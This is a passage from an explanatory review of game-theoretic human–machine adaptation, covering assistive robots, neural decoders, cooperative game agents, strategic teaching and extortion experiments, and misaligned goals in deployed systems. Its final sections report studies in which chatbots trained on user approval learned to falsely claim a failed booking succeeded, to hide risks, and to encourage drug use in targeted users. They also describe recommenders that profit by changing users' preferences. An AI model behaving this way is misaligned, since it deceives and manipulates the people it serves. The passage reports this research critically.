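Another 60 people played three larger versions, 20 in each, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. These also converged. The machine had to test each slope separately, so a round took three trials when one side had two numbers and five when both did. Participants found it harder to search in two directions, and trials in those versions lasted 25 seconds. The largest version therefore took almost 21 minutes, compared with just over three for the basic one.

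Before, during and after the game, participants had to find the smallest circle in a test trial, and anyone who failed five times had to leave. The results therefore describe people who could already minimise the circle, an ability the algorithm assumes. The cost function was also about as easy to minimise as it could be, since the person's best action never depended on the machine's fixed number.

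The main limitation, as in the bar game, is that the experimenters prescribed the cost. With a real preference, there may be no right answer to check the machine's guess against. Isa and colleagues propose testing walking next because people tend to minimise the energy they use when they walk, and researchers can measure that energy from a walker's breathing. Researchers could then compare the algorithm with existing methods that use those measurements to adjust an exoskeleton. But a walker would have to settle into a new best gait within each trial, which may take longer than moving a mouse.

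### A robot that shares the work

The wrist robot described earlier solves a much smaller inverse problem. Participants wore a robotic exoskeleton with a one-kilogram load and moved their wrists to follow a target on a screen. The robot's program already had the target's path, so it only had to find out how much effort a person would put into staying close to the target.

The program modelled the person as minimising, over the next 1.5 seconds,

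½∫(θ₁ × position error² + θ₂ × velocity error² + effort²) dt.

It fixed the weight on effort at 1, since the overall scale of the weights is arbitrary, and looked for the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that best explained the person's force over the last quarter of a second. It could update this estimate about 100 times a second. As a check, the researchers asked ten people to follow the target for a minute and relax for a minute. The estimate of θ₁ rose while they were active and dropped close to zero when they relaxed.

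The robot then calculated its movements by solving for its side of a Nash equilibrium with the modelled person. The quantity it minimized included the tracking error, its own effort and the person's effort. A setting, λ, determined how it weighted the two efforts. At λ = 0 the robot's effort counted three times as much as the person's, at λ = 0.5 they counted equally, and at λ = 1 the person's counted three times as much.

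Twenty other people alternated between trials with the robot's help at λ = 0.5 and trials without help. With help, they used less force, their wrist muscles were less active, and they followed the target more accurately (P < 0.001 for each). Both the person and the robot adapted. Differences between people accounted for about 74% of the variation in the estimates, and the forces of the person and the robot became better coordinated over successive trials.

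The same 20 people then tried four values of λ. At higher values, they used less force and the robot supplied more, while their position accuracy hardly changed. At λ = 1, people became more passive, and the differences between individuals no longer matched those at the other settings. Coordination was best at λ = 0.5 and 0.7.

Someone lifting loads all day would welcome less effort, but a patient in rehabilitation may need the effort to recover. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* suggests starting with a lot of help and gradually reducing it, but the experiments didn't test this as a way of teaching. The trials without help lasted a minute each and came between the assisted ones, so they can't show whether weeks of assistance would improve or weaken a person's skill. All the participants were young adults without known impairments. The experimenters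 set λ, so the robot had no way of learning which value a person would want.

### Interfaces that learn to read muscles

A neural interface uses a decoder to turn signals from the body into commands for a device, and the decoder can adjust while the user practises. Madduri (2024) modelled this as a game between user and decoder in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, and tested the model's predictions with Amy Orsborn and Samuel Burden at the University of Washington.

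Their group published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. According to El Periódico's *Crean interfaces neuronales que permiten controlar dispositivos e implantes con el pensamiento* (2026), 14 people took part. They used muscle activity in their forearms, although the headline refers to control by thought. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, describes how they tensed these muscles to move a blue dot towards a red one. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025), which reused the task, describes a loop in which users change how they move in response to the decoder and the algorithm follows their changing signals.

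Tracking improved with practice. The decoder's starting settings made no difference to performance, but its learning rate did, and Madduri found that some rates could disrupt co-adaptation. A user learning to produce a useful signal may make little progress if the signal's meaning keeps changing. This problem differs from the one in the bar game, where faster machines gave people a better outcome.

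Madduri also varied a penalty in the decoder's objective that discouraged strong amplification of the user's signals. Changing the penalty changed users' effort but not how well they tracked the target. A game in which each side chooses one number shows how this can happen. The user turns a desired movement of 1 into a muscle signal E, and the decoder multiplies it by D, so the cursor moves by DE. The user minimises (1 − DE)² + aE², and the decoder minimises (1 − DE)² + bD². If a and b are both 0.01, the pair can settle with E and D at about 0.995, and the cursor covers 99% of the distance. If b rises to 0.04, D falls to 0.7 and E rises to 1.4. The cursor still covers 98% of the distance, but the user's signal is about 40% stronger.

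These decoders have almost the same tracking error, but one of them is more tiring to use. Whether that is bad depends on the purpose. As with the wrist robot, a therapist might choose the decoder that makes the user work harder.

It's less clear what the users were learning. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that the method recovers how the user and decoder behave together but does not, in general, uniquely identify how the user adapts. Inferring costs poses a similar difficulty, because more than one account of the user may fit the same data. The framework could still predict what happens with decoders like those in the experiment. Its predictions for a very different decoder would be less reliable, because two accounts that fit the old data equally well might lead to different predictions for the new decoder.

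*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* sets out a theory in which user learning alone is enough for optimal performance if the fixed decoder is the right one, so an adaptive decoder is not necessarily better. In practice, the right fixed decoder is hard to find, especially when users' bodies differ and their signals drift.

### Teammates in a kitchen

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must coordinate who fetches, cooks and serves. Researchers use versions of it to test whether a program can work with an unfamiliar partner. Both players share one score, so the program is given the goal, but it has to infer how its partner plans to reach it.

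*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, a program that sorts partners into types while they play. Its developers recorded games between many different programs and trained a neural network to summarise each player's style as a short list of numbers. They then grouped similar styles into types and trained TALENTS to cooperate with each type, without using any recordings of people.

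During a game, TALENTS uses each type to predict its partner's next action. Types that predict well gain weight, and TALENTS plays as if its partner belonged to the type with the most weight. After each step, it also redistributes a small share of the total weight evenly among all the types, so that none drops out completely.

This sharing matters when people change their minds. Suppose there are two types, and at each step the one that currently fits gives the partner's actual action a probability of 80%, while the other gives it 20%. After ten steps without sharing, the first type has about a million times the weight of the second. If the partner then switches, the second type needs more than ten steps to overtake the first. If the program spreads a tenth of the weight evenly across the types at each step, the second type needs only two steps.

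The researchers recruited 119 people online, and each played four-minute rounds with TALENTS and two other programs. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either alternative. People also rated it higher for trust and smooth teamwork than a program trained to work with a varied population without sorting it into types. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention questions. Judging from the reported statistics, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. The researchers report no significant change in workload and didn't measure whether people got better at the cooking game.

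TALENTS adjusts to its partner but doesn't plan for the partner adjusting back. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained a program to do so. In their kitchen game, two players had to make one of three dishes without talking, and each dish needed an ingredient from both. The team first wrote simple programs with fixed habits, then trained a second group to work with them. This second group learned to wait and see which dish its partner was making. Finally, the team froze the second group's policies and trained NestRL with them as partners. Since its partners waited, NestRL learned to start first. It committed to a dish before its partner in about 80% of test games with other programs.

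Freezing each group prevented partners from inventing a private code. Programs that learned together succeeded in every game with their training partners but in fewer than 19% of games with unfamiliar ones.

In another test, some partners could make only certain dishes. NestRL learned to pick up a single ingredient and hold it while the partner reacted, much as the assisting machine tries a new slope to see what the person does. When the ingredient didn't suit the partner, NestRL switched dishes 61% of the time. It succeeded in only 21% of those games, but in none of the games where it kept to the same dish.

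Twenty-five people then played ten games with NestRL and ten with PACE, the strongest of the existing programs. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (P = 0.024). Their success rate rose over successive games in a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. They also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive. As with TALENTS, the study doesn't show whether people's own skill changed. Someone who has learned to follow a decisive partner may have learned little about coordinating with a hesitant one.

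NestRL succeeded largely by leading, which helped because every dish was worth the same to both players. If the person had wanted the salad that NestRL didn't choose, the same behaviour would have delivered a dish efficiently, but not the one they wanted. Biswas and colleagues leave such hidden goals, and goals that only partly agree, to future work.

### Help with decisions

There is less evidence about advice than about movement. Isa and colleagues suggest applying their algorithm to systems that support human decisions, but they haven't tried it. The closest result so far comes from Li and Yin, who found that the helpful version of their altered explanations made people's judgments more accurate in three of four tasks. But the researchers had chosen accuracy as the goal, so the program didn't have to learn what each person wanted.

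Mirsky and colleagues use the example of an assistant that organises a busy week. The user states some preferences, and the assistant must infer others from past behaviour. It must also tell lasting priorities from temporary constraints and recognise when priorities have changed. If someone accepts every meeting the assistant proposes, they may like the schedule, or they may have stopped checking it. The assistant can't tell which from the accepted meetings alone, just as responses to fixed numbers weren't enough to locate the 0.7.

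An assistant can't easily try two policies and compare the responses, as in the bar game. Moving a meeting as an experiment affects other people, and the user may not find out for weeks whether the change was good. Asking the user is often better, but constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

The effect on the person's own abilities is also harder to see. Mirsky and colleagues point out that success at a task can hide misunderstandings, excessive dependence or a failure to learn anything lasting. They recommend testing whether people's knowledge and skills persist after the assistance ends. They cite long-term evidence linking heavier voluntary use of chatbots to greater dependence, but this evidence doesn't establish that chatbots caused the dependence, since people already inclined to depend on a chatbot may use one more.

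### The same probe with a different cost

The algorithm that serves the person and the one that steered them in Experiment 3 both compare trials that differ only in the slope of a straight-line policy. In the game with the person's cost c_H, a person will stay at the point through which the line passes only if

∂c_H/∂h + L ∂c_H/∂m = 0

at that point. The steering machine keeps the point fixed at its own ideal and changes L, using measurements of its own cost, until the person stays there. The assisting machine keeps the same two slopes and moves the point, using only the two players' actions, until the person stays there under both. That can happen only where both derivatives are zero.

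In the bar game, steering leads to the machine's ideal point, while assistance leads to the person's. The designers determine which outcome the trials lead to by choosing whose cost function the machine minimises.

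## How people teach, exploit and punish learning machines

The steering and assisting algorithms both relied on people to respond to each policy with whatever suited them best at the time. Someone who realises that a machine is learning from them can instead accept a worse result now to change what the machine does later. Economists call this strategic teaching, and it can turn a machine that seems to hold the advantage into the follower.

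### A market game against five programs

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, asked people to run a firm with one competitor, which was a computer program. The study appeared in the journal *Economic Theory* in 2010. In each of 40 rounds, both firms chose how many units to produce. The price was 109 minus the total output, with a minimum of zero, and each unit cost 1 to make. If the person produces q units and the program r, the person's profit is

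(108 − q − r)q,

as long as the total is no more than 109. The best response to r is (108 − r)/2. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. A leader that commits to 54 units does better, because the follower's best response is then 27. The leader earns 1,458 and the follower 729.

The five programs learned in different ways:

- Best response chose the most profitable reply to the person's last output.
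- Fictitious play chose the most profitable reply to the whole record of the person's outputs.
- Imitation copied whichever firm's output had earned more in the last round.
- Reinforcement learning picked at random, favouring outputs that had earned the most so far and others close to them.
- Trial and error moved its output by four units at a time, carrying on in the same direction if its profit rose and turning back if it fell.

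The researchers added noise to four of the five algorithms because people in a pilot study had guessed the rules too easily. The fifth, reinforcement learning, was already random. Participants knew that their competitor was a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which algorithm. After each round they saw both firms' outputs and profits. Most of the 681 participants played online for a place in a public high-score table, and 50 played for cash in a laboratory in Bonn. Many played more than once.

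### Teaching a program to give way

Suppose both firms are at the Nash equilibrium and the person raises output from 36 to 54. The price drops, and the person earns 972 that round instead of 1,296. The best-response program then cuts its output to 27, and the person earns 1,458. The person earns 324 less than at equilibrium in the first round and 162 more in each later round, so they break even after two more rounds and are ahead after that.

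Fictitious play takes longer to teach. After ten rounds at 36, a single round at 54 lowers the program's output by less than one unit, because the older rounds still count. The person has to keep losing money for some time before the program lowers its output substantially.

These are the average outputs in the main internet version, with the profits of people playing for the first time:

| Program | People's output | Program's output | People's average profit, first game |
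|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 | Slightly below 1,296 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | Slightly below 1,296 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | Slightly below 1,296 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 35.7 | Lower than against those three |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 | Less than half of that against the first three |

People earned more than the program except when it learned by imitation. Those who played again generally improved, and on average they earned more than the Nash profit against both best response and fictitious play.

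People could have reached a high output without teaching the programs, by stumbling on 54 through trial and error, as participants in the bar game could have found the leader's position. Dürsch and colleagues therefore simulated a player who knew what the program was about to do, noise included, and always chose the most profitable reply for that round. Returning players earned more than this simulated player against the best-response, trial-and-error and reinforcement-learning programs. They couldn't have predicted the noise, so they must have gained by influencing what the programs did next. But people chose whether to return to the internet experiment, and those who did may have been keener or better than average.

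One participant found a way to earn more against the best-response program than a leader does, by repeating a cycle of outputs close to 108, 70, 54 and 42. The first output floods the market and loses 108, but it drives the program's output to zero. The next three earn 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638 while the program gradually raises its output again. The cycle averages 1,520 per round, and the best possible cycle of whole-number outputs averages only 1,522. The participant commented "tried to trick him" and, later, "tricked him".

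The highest scores came more from luck. Nine of the top ten players faced reinforcement learning, which sometimes got stuck at a low output after a few early rewards. The overall winner averaged 2,117 against a program that had settled at around ten units, and described their strategy as a rule of thumb.

How people were paid also affected how much they produced. First-time players in the laboratory averaged 43.1 units when their pay depended on profit and 48.2 when they received a fixed €10. Internet players may therefore have been aggressive partly because they had no money at stake. But even the laboratory players whose pay depended on profit produced well above the Nash quantity of 36. In a similar earlier experiment where people competed with each other, they produced about 9% less than the Nash quantity.

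### Why imitation was hard to exploit

Both firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above the cost of production, the firm that produces more earns more. Suppose the person produces 54 units and the imitation program produces 36. The person earns 972 and the program 648, so the program copies the 54, at which point neither firm makes a profit. A best-response program would have cut its output to 27 instead. The person's best reply is now to cut their output to 27, which leaves the program as the leader with twice the person's profit, even though it has no foresight and never calculates a best response.

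Low output doesn't last either. If both firms produce 27 units, each earns 1,458. If noise then raises the program's output to 29 for one round, it earns more than the person that round, so it keeps producing 29. If noise instead lowers its output to 25, the person earns more and the program copies the person's 27. The program therefore keeps only the increases, and its output rises over time. Among returning players, 16% tried starting with low output against this program, compared with 1% of first-timers, but profits against it remained the lowest of the five.

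A program that people can't exploit may still be a poor choice for its owner. When people played against the imitation program, both players' profits fell during the game. Fictitious play was the most successful program, with a profit of more than 1,000 per round by the end, even though people pushed it into the follower's role.

*The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019), a review of 90 experiments with computer players, also found that people often learned to exploit the programs. They did so even when the programs responded to their play and they knew little about how the programs worked. But more sophisticated algorithms beat people in some settings, including auctions in which buyers and sellers could post and accept offers at any time. The evidence that people can exploit learning machines comes mostly from simple programs that look one round ahead. The adversaries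 that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on simulated people planned over a whole game and shaped what the person learned.

### Noticing a pattern and noticing a learner

To exploit a program, people first have to notice a pattern in its behaviour. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, tested this with rock-paper-scissors. One of their computer opponents played the option that its previous choice beats, such as scissors after rock, on 70% of rounds and chose at random on the rest. Another always chose at random.

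Forty people played 180 rounds against each kind of opponent, in blocks of 90. They won 49.4% of rounds against the predictable opponent and 33.4% against the random one. Someone who knew the rule could have won about 80%, so people gained only about a third of the available advantage. In a second experiment with a different rule, another 40 people won about 47%.

People were most likely to make the right move after a win and least likely after a loss. This matters for teaching, which usually begins with a loss. However, the computers in this study didn't learn, so the participants couldn't have changed the pattern.

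*A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* (Asher, Craig and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that compared learning and non-learning computer players in the stag hunt. People moved a token around a five-by-five board, where they could catch a hare alone or corner a more valuable stag with the computer's help. Four of the computer players followed fixed strategies, one of which was to act at random. The fifth adjusted its choices according to its past rewards and losses.

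People took longer over each move with the adaptive player than with any of the others. They also took a longer path across the board in games that ended without a reward. Asher and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to lead the adaptive player towards stags, having learned that they could influence it. Unpredictability alone doesn't explain the extra time, since the random player was unpredictable too. But people may also take longer when an opponent is almost predictable, and the time they spent doesn't show what they were trying to do.

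### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

People use strategic teaching to get a better result later. They also turn down rewards when they think the other player is taking too much. Some of the clearest evidence involves a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relationship between the two players' average scores.

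In the usual version of the game, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer scores 5 and the other player 0. A strong version of the extortion strategy enforces

person's score − 1 = (program's score − 1)/3.

Whatever the person does, the program gains three times as much as they do, compared with constant mutual betrayal.

The program betrays in the first round. After that, its choice depends on the previous round. If both players cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.692. If it betrayed and the person cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.538. If the person betrayed, it never cooperates.

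If the person always cooperates, the program cooperates in about 63.6% of rounds in the long run. The person then averages 0.636 × 3, or 1.91 points per round, and the program averages 0.636 × 3 + 0.364 × 5, or 3.73. If the person always betrays, both score 1, so full cooperation gains the person 0.91 and the program 2.73. Full cooperation is therefore the person's best response, and it gives the program more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. As in Experiment 3 of the bar game, one player has committed to a policy that makes its preferred outcome the other player's best choice.

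A generous strategy instead gives the program the larger loss when the person betrays it. It enforces a linear relationship between their average scores, in which both can score 3, but the program's score falls three times as far below 3 as the person's does. Someone who always betrayed the program would average 2.23 and leave it with 0.69. The person would still do best by cooperating, in which case both would score 3.

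### Refusing to cooperate

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested extortionate and generous strategies on 60 biology students. Each student played 60 rounds for money against one of four programs, a strong and a mild version of each strategy. The instructions didn't reveal whether the other player was a person or a program.

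Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory requires. The generous programs earned less than their human partners, but over 18% more than the extortionate programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generous ones.

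Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cut cooperation by ten percentage points lost about 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, in which someone gives up money to make an unfair player lose more. Over half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

Students could have produced much of this result by simply copying the other player's last move, without meaning to punish anyone. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the other player had cooperated, and 22.0% otherwise. The extortionate programs opened with betrayal and never cooperated after both players had betrayed. A student who began by cooperating and then copied such a program would at best have alternated betrayals with it until both betrayed in the same round, usually within the first ten. Neither would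 have cooperated after that. The generous programs opened with cooperation, so the same student would have cooperated with them throughout.

Even deliberate punishment could not have taught these programs anything, because they had no learning rule and would have played the sixtieth round by the same probabilities as the second. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports a similar failure with human extortioners, who could earn a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Their partners withheld cooperation, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. *Outlearning extortioners* argues from theory that holding out with "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

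### What happens when people know it is a program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the students had resisted because they thought they might be playing against a person, or because 60 rounds were too few to learn that cooperation benefited them. They had 256 students play against the strong versions of the two strategies. Half knew they were playing a program, and within each half, some played 60 rounds and others 500.

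The extortionate program earned more than the generous one in only one combination of conditions, when people knew about the program and played 500 rounds. It averaged 2.943 points per round, compared with 2.263 for the generous program. People cooperated at similar rates with both, 68.4% of the time with the extortionate program and 64.5% with the generous one. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100.

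When people knew they were playing a program, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds. When people didn't know, the generous program earned more, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. So longer games didn't make people give in when their opponent could have been another person. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine.

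The experiment did not test how people react to a machine that works for someone. Nobody in the laboratory benefited from the program's high score, so people had little reason to resent it. A program that sets prices for a company earns money for its owners, and customers who know that may react more as they would to a person.

The linear relation implies that students who faced extortion for 500 rounds averaged about 1.65 points, while those who faced generosity averaged about 2.75. The extorted students improved their scores by cooperating more, but they couldn't choose a different partner. The balance of power also matters between people. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* included a treatment in which partners could be replaced. In that treatment, stronger players who practised extortion earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and the extortioners'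 partners earned 16.1 cents. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people's attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in other games.

### Why nobody held out in the bar game

In Experiment 3, the machine's cost fell towards zero while the person's lowest possible cost rose by a fifth. Participants could have punished the machine, for example by holding the cursor at 0.2 instead of 0. At the machine's final slope of 5/11, this would have added 0.016 to the person's cost and 0.026 to the machine's.

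Holding out would also have worked, because this machine was learning. Suppose a participant had kept the cursor at h whatever the slope, L. The machine's cost would then have been

h²(L²/2 − L + 1),

which is lowest at L = 1, the slope at which the machine copies the person. The machine began with that slope, and its own search would have kept it nearby, which would have spared the participant the rise in cost.

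This would have raised a participant's cost very little at first. If the machine tested a slope of 1.1, the best cursor position would move from 0.2 to about 0.228, and ignoring the change would raise the participant's cost by only 0.0003 in that trial. By following the change, participants raised the machine's cost, which led the search to lower the slope. They gave up the lead through small adjustments that each made the bar a little shorter.

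Participants in the bar game had no way of knowing this, because they could see neither that the machine was learning nor what they lost as a result. In the market game, the screen showed the competitor's profit after every round, and in the prisoner's dilemma the two moves determine both players' scores. Without such information, participants in the bar game couldn't object to the machine's share.

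Extra rounds don't always help the person. A long game gives a teacher more rounds to recover the initial loss, as in the market game. Against a program that can't learn, more rounds mainly help people discover that they should give in, as they did after 500 rounds of extortion. These comparisons come from different games with different instructions and rewards. A version of Experiment 3 that showed half the participants the machine's falling cost would better test whether seeing the gain is enough to make people resist.

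### Telling people that they are training a machine

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied what people do when they are told that a machine is learning. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down $2 out of $10 costs that player $2.

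Participants who were told that their answers would train an AI system to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than participants who weren't, giving up money to teach the system to be fair. They did so even when they would not benefit from the training themselves. They also kept rejecting more unfair offers when they later returned to play without training anything.

The first result fits strategic teaching, except that a person who will never meet the trained system can't earn back what they gave up. They may be teaching on behalf of others, or acting on what they think is right. The persistence is harder to explain as teaching and looks more like habit. Either way, a developer who treats these answers as a record of which offers people would normally accept will be misled, because the answers partly describe how people want the machine to behave.

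### Letting the machine send messages

Information can also come from the machine. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall and colleagues let a learning algorithm exchange simple messages with its partner during repeated games. The messages didn't directly affect payoffs or bind either player, so game theorists would call them cheap talk. The algorithm could use them to propose a plan or respond to what its partner had just done.

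The algorithm cooperated with people about as much as people cooperate with each other when it used these signals, but often failed to establish a cooperative pattern with them otherwise. A single move can be hard to interpret, since a betrayal may be punishment for the previous round, an attempt to exploit the other player, or a random test. A short message can explain the move before the other player retaliates.

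Both players could gain from cooperating in these games, so the results don't show that signals would protect a person from a machine with opposed goals. A message can clarify a threat as easily as an offer. If an extortionate program explained its rule, people might cooperate in far fewer than 500 rounds, or they might see the unfairness so clearly that they refused.

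## How misaligned goals arise outside the laboratory

In the bar game, the researchers deliberately gave the two players different goals. Companies that build chatbots, or the recommender systems that choose which posts and videos people see, also have to give their systems a goal. That goal can differ from the user's because the number the system is designed to increase is a poor substitute for what the user wants, because the company wants something else, or because the system changes what the user wants.

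### Clicks and approval as substitutes

A recommender's developer can count clicks, and a chatbot's developer can count how often users press a thumbs-up button. These counts are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that developers hope will rise and fall with something they can't measure, such as whether an evening of videos was worth the time.

A proxy reward could work against the person even in the bar game. Suppose the designers wanted to help the person but had no access to the person's cost, so they rewarded the machine for cursor movement as a sign of interest. If the machine kept switching the hidden number between 0 and 0.6, the person's best cursor position would jump between about −0.133 and 0.067, and the person would have to keep moving to follow it. The person would do best if the machine held the hidden number at 0.7, but they could then stop moving, and the machine would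 get about the worst possible score.

Approval seems closer to what people want, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways it can mislead. People may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, rate advice before its consequences appear, or give a good rating because they can't see what the chatbot did. Developers still have reasons to use approval. It is free, while paid raters are expensive, and a chatbot that pleases people may attract more use.

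### When the operator wants something else

The organisation that runs a system, its operator, could measure the user's interests very well and still pursue its own. For example, a shop's AI assistant might recommend the product with the highest profit margin. The difference in goals comes from the business, so better measurement wouldn't remove it.

A fundraising experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how directly an operator can set such a goal. The researchers told a language model to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Every penny raised came from a participant's bonus. Some donors may have been glad to give, so this doesn't prove that their interests suffered, but the instruction would have been the same for someone who needed the money.

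The company that supplies the model may also have its own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to them.

### Which version of Bob counts?

Even without commercial pressure and with an exact measure of a person's preferences, developers would still have to decide which preferences to serve if the machine could change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary user called Bob.

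At first, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
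| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over five steps, a system that never shows Bob a conspiracy theory earns 50 points, because he stays as he was and gives it 10 each time. If the system shows him one at every step, original Bob would score the whole sequence at −500 and converted Bob would score it at 500. The scores Bob gives at the time add up to 300, because he gives −100 for the first step and 100 for each of the next four.

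| Whose preferences count (totals computed) | Do nothing every time | Show conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob's at each step | 50 | 300 |
| Bob's at the end | 50 | 500 |

"Maximise Bob's reward" therefore rewards the system for leaving Bob alone if outcomes are scored by his starting preferences, and for converting him if they are scored by his preferences at each step or at the end. In the latter two cases, the system gets a high score by changing Bob's preferences so that he approves of what he once objected to.

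The length of the interaction also matters. Over n steps, doing nothing earns 10n points. If Bob's preferences at each step count, converting him earns 100n − 200 points, which is more than doing nothing if the interaction lasts at least three steps. If only his final preferences count, converting him is better even in a single step, earning 100 points instead of 10.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks resemble the version that counts preferences at each step, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the version that counts final preferences, because raters judge a response after it has had a chance to influence them. Both comparisons are simplified, and while they suggest that these systems have an incentive to change people, they don't show whether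 any real system has learned to do so.

### Why the starting preferences aren't a safe default

Using Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most readers would probably want, but only because the story begins before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he were already one, a system following the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest, it would try to revive it. Asking him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he might say he wanted more of the same.

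In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would come to rate every step of that life at −10.

One objection to the story of Bob is that the numbers decide the result. If original Bob hated conversion enough, he could score it at −1,000, and five steps of conspiracy theories would then total −600. But converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply. Carroll and colleagues note that each version would keep responding to the other's numbers without ever settling. To stop this, someone would have to decide how to compare the two versions' feelings.

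A different story has exactly the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Someone could reasonably side with Bob before his change and Diana after hers. No rule based only on the scores can do that, because the scores are identical. The cases differ in whether the change was legitimate, which the scores don't measure.

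Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looked only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, but it might choose clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Each rule either led to influence that they considered undesirable in some example or was so cautious that it often prevented the system from doing anything.

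These are all thought experiments in which the researchers chose the scores and knew exactly how each action would change the person. They show that a rule can fail, but they can't show how often it would fail with real users or how easily a real recommender could change someone's views.

### The safety argument, premise by premise

A gap between goals is a safety problem if the machine can also get its way. The argument that adaptive machines are dangerous has four premises:

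1. Some learning rules let a machine select the outcome of its interaction with a person.
2. Deployed systems adapt to people's responses.
3. The goals of those systems differ from the goals of the people who use them.
4. People often can't notice or counter what the machine is doing.

A system for which all four are true could lead people to outcomes they would reject if they understood what was happening. Evidence from separate systems is weaker, because the systems that steer people well may not be the ones with harmful goals.

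Experiment 3 of the bar game supports the first premise in a small game. The experiments on teaching and punishment showed that people's ability to resist depends on what they can see. It is harder to tell whether deployed systems adapt and have goals that differ from their users'.

"Adapt" could mean that a chatbot changes its approach during a conversation, or over several conversations with the same person. It could also mean that the developer trains the next version on many people's reactions. The safety argument could hold even if chatbots adapt only through retraining. The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues built, for example, influenced people without learning anything during the game.

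### Training a chatbot on approval

Some deployed systems probably adapt through retraining. Williams and colleagues cite accounts of chatbot developers who repeatedly release a model and train on users' reactions, and describe this cycle as standard for recommender systems.

They tested what the cycle might do to a chatbot's behaviour by having other language models play the users and give feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. After each round, they used the conversations with especially good or bad ratings to train the next version. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

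In one setting, a user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, the chatbot left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and more of the simulated users went ahead. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to encourage users who said they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence.

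These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Harmful behaviour also increased when the team repeated the training with Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The effect therefore isn't limited to one model, although all these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### Singling out a few users

A chatbot can learn to encourage drug use even if most users disapprove. The researchers changed the therapy-like setting so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

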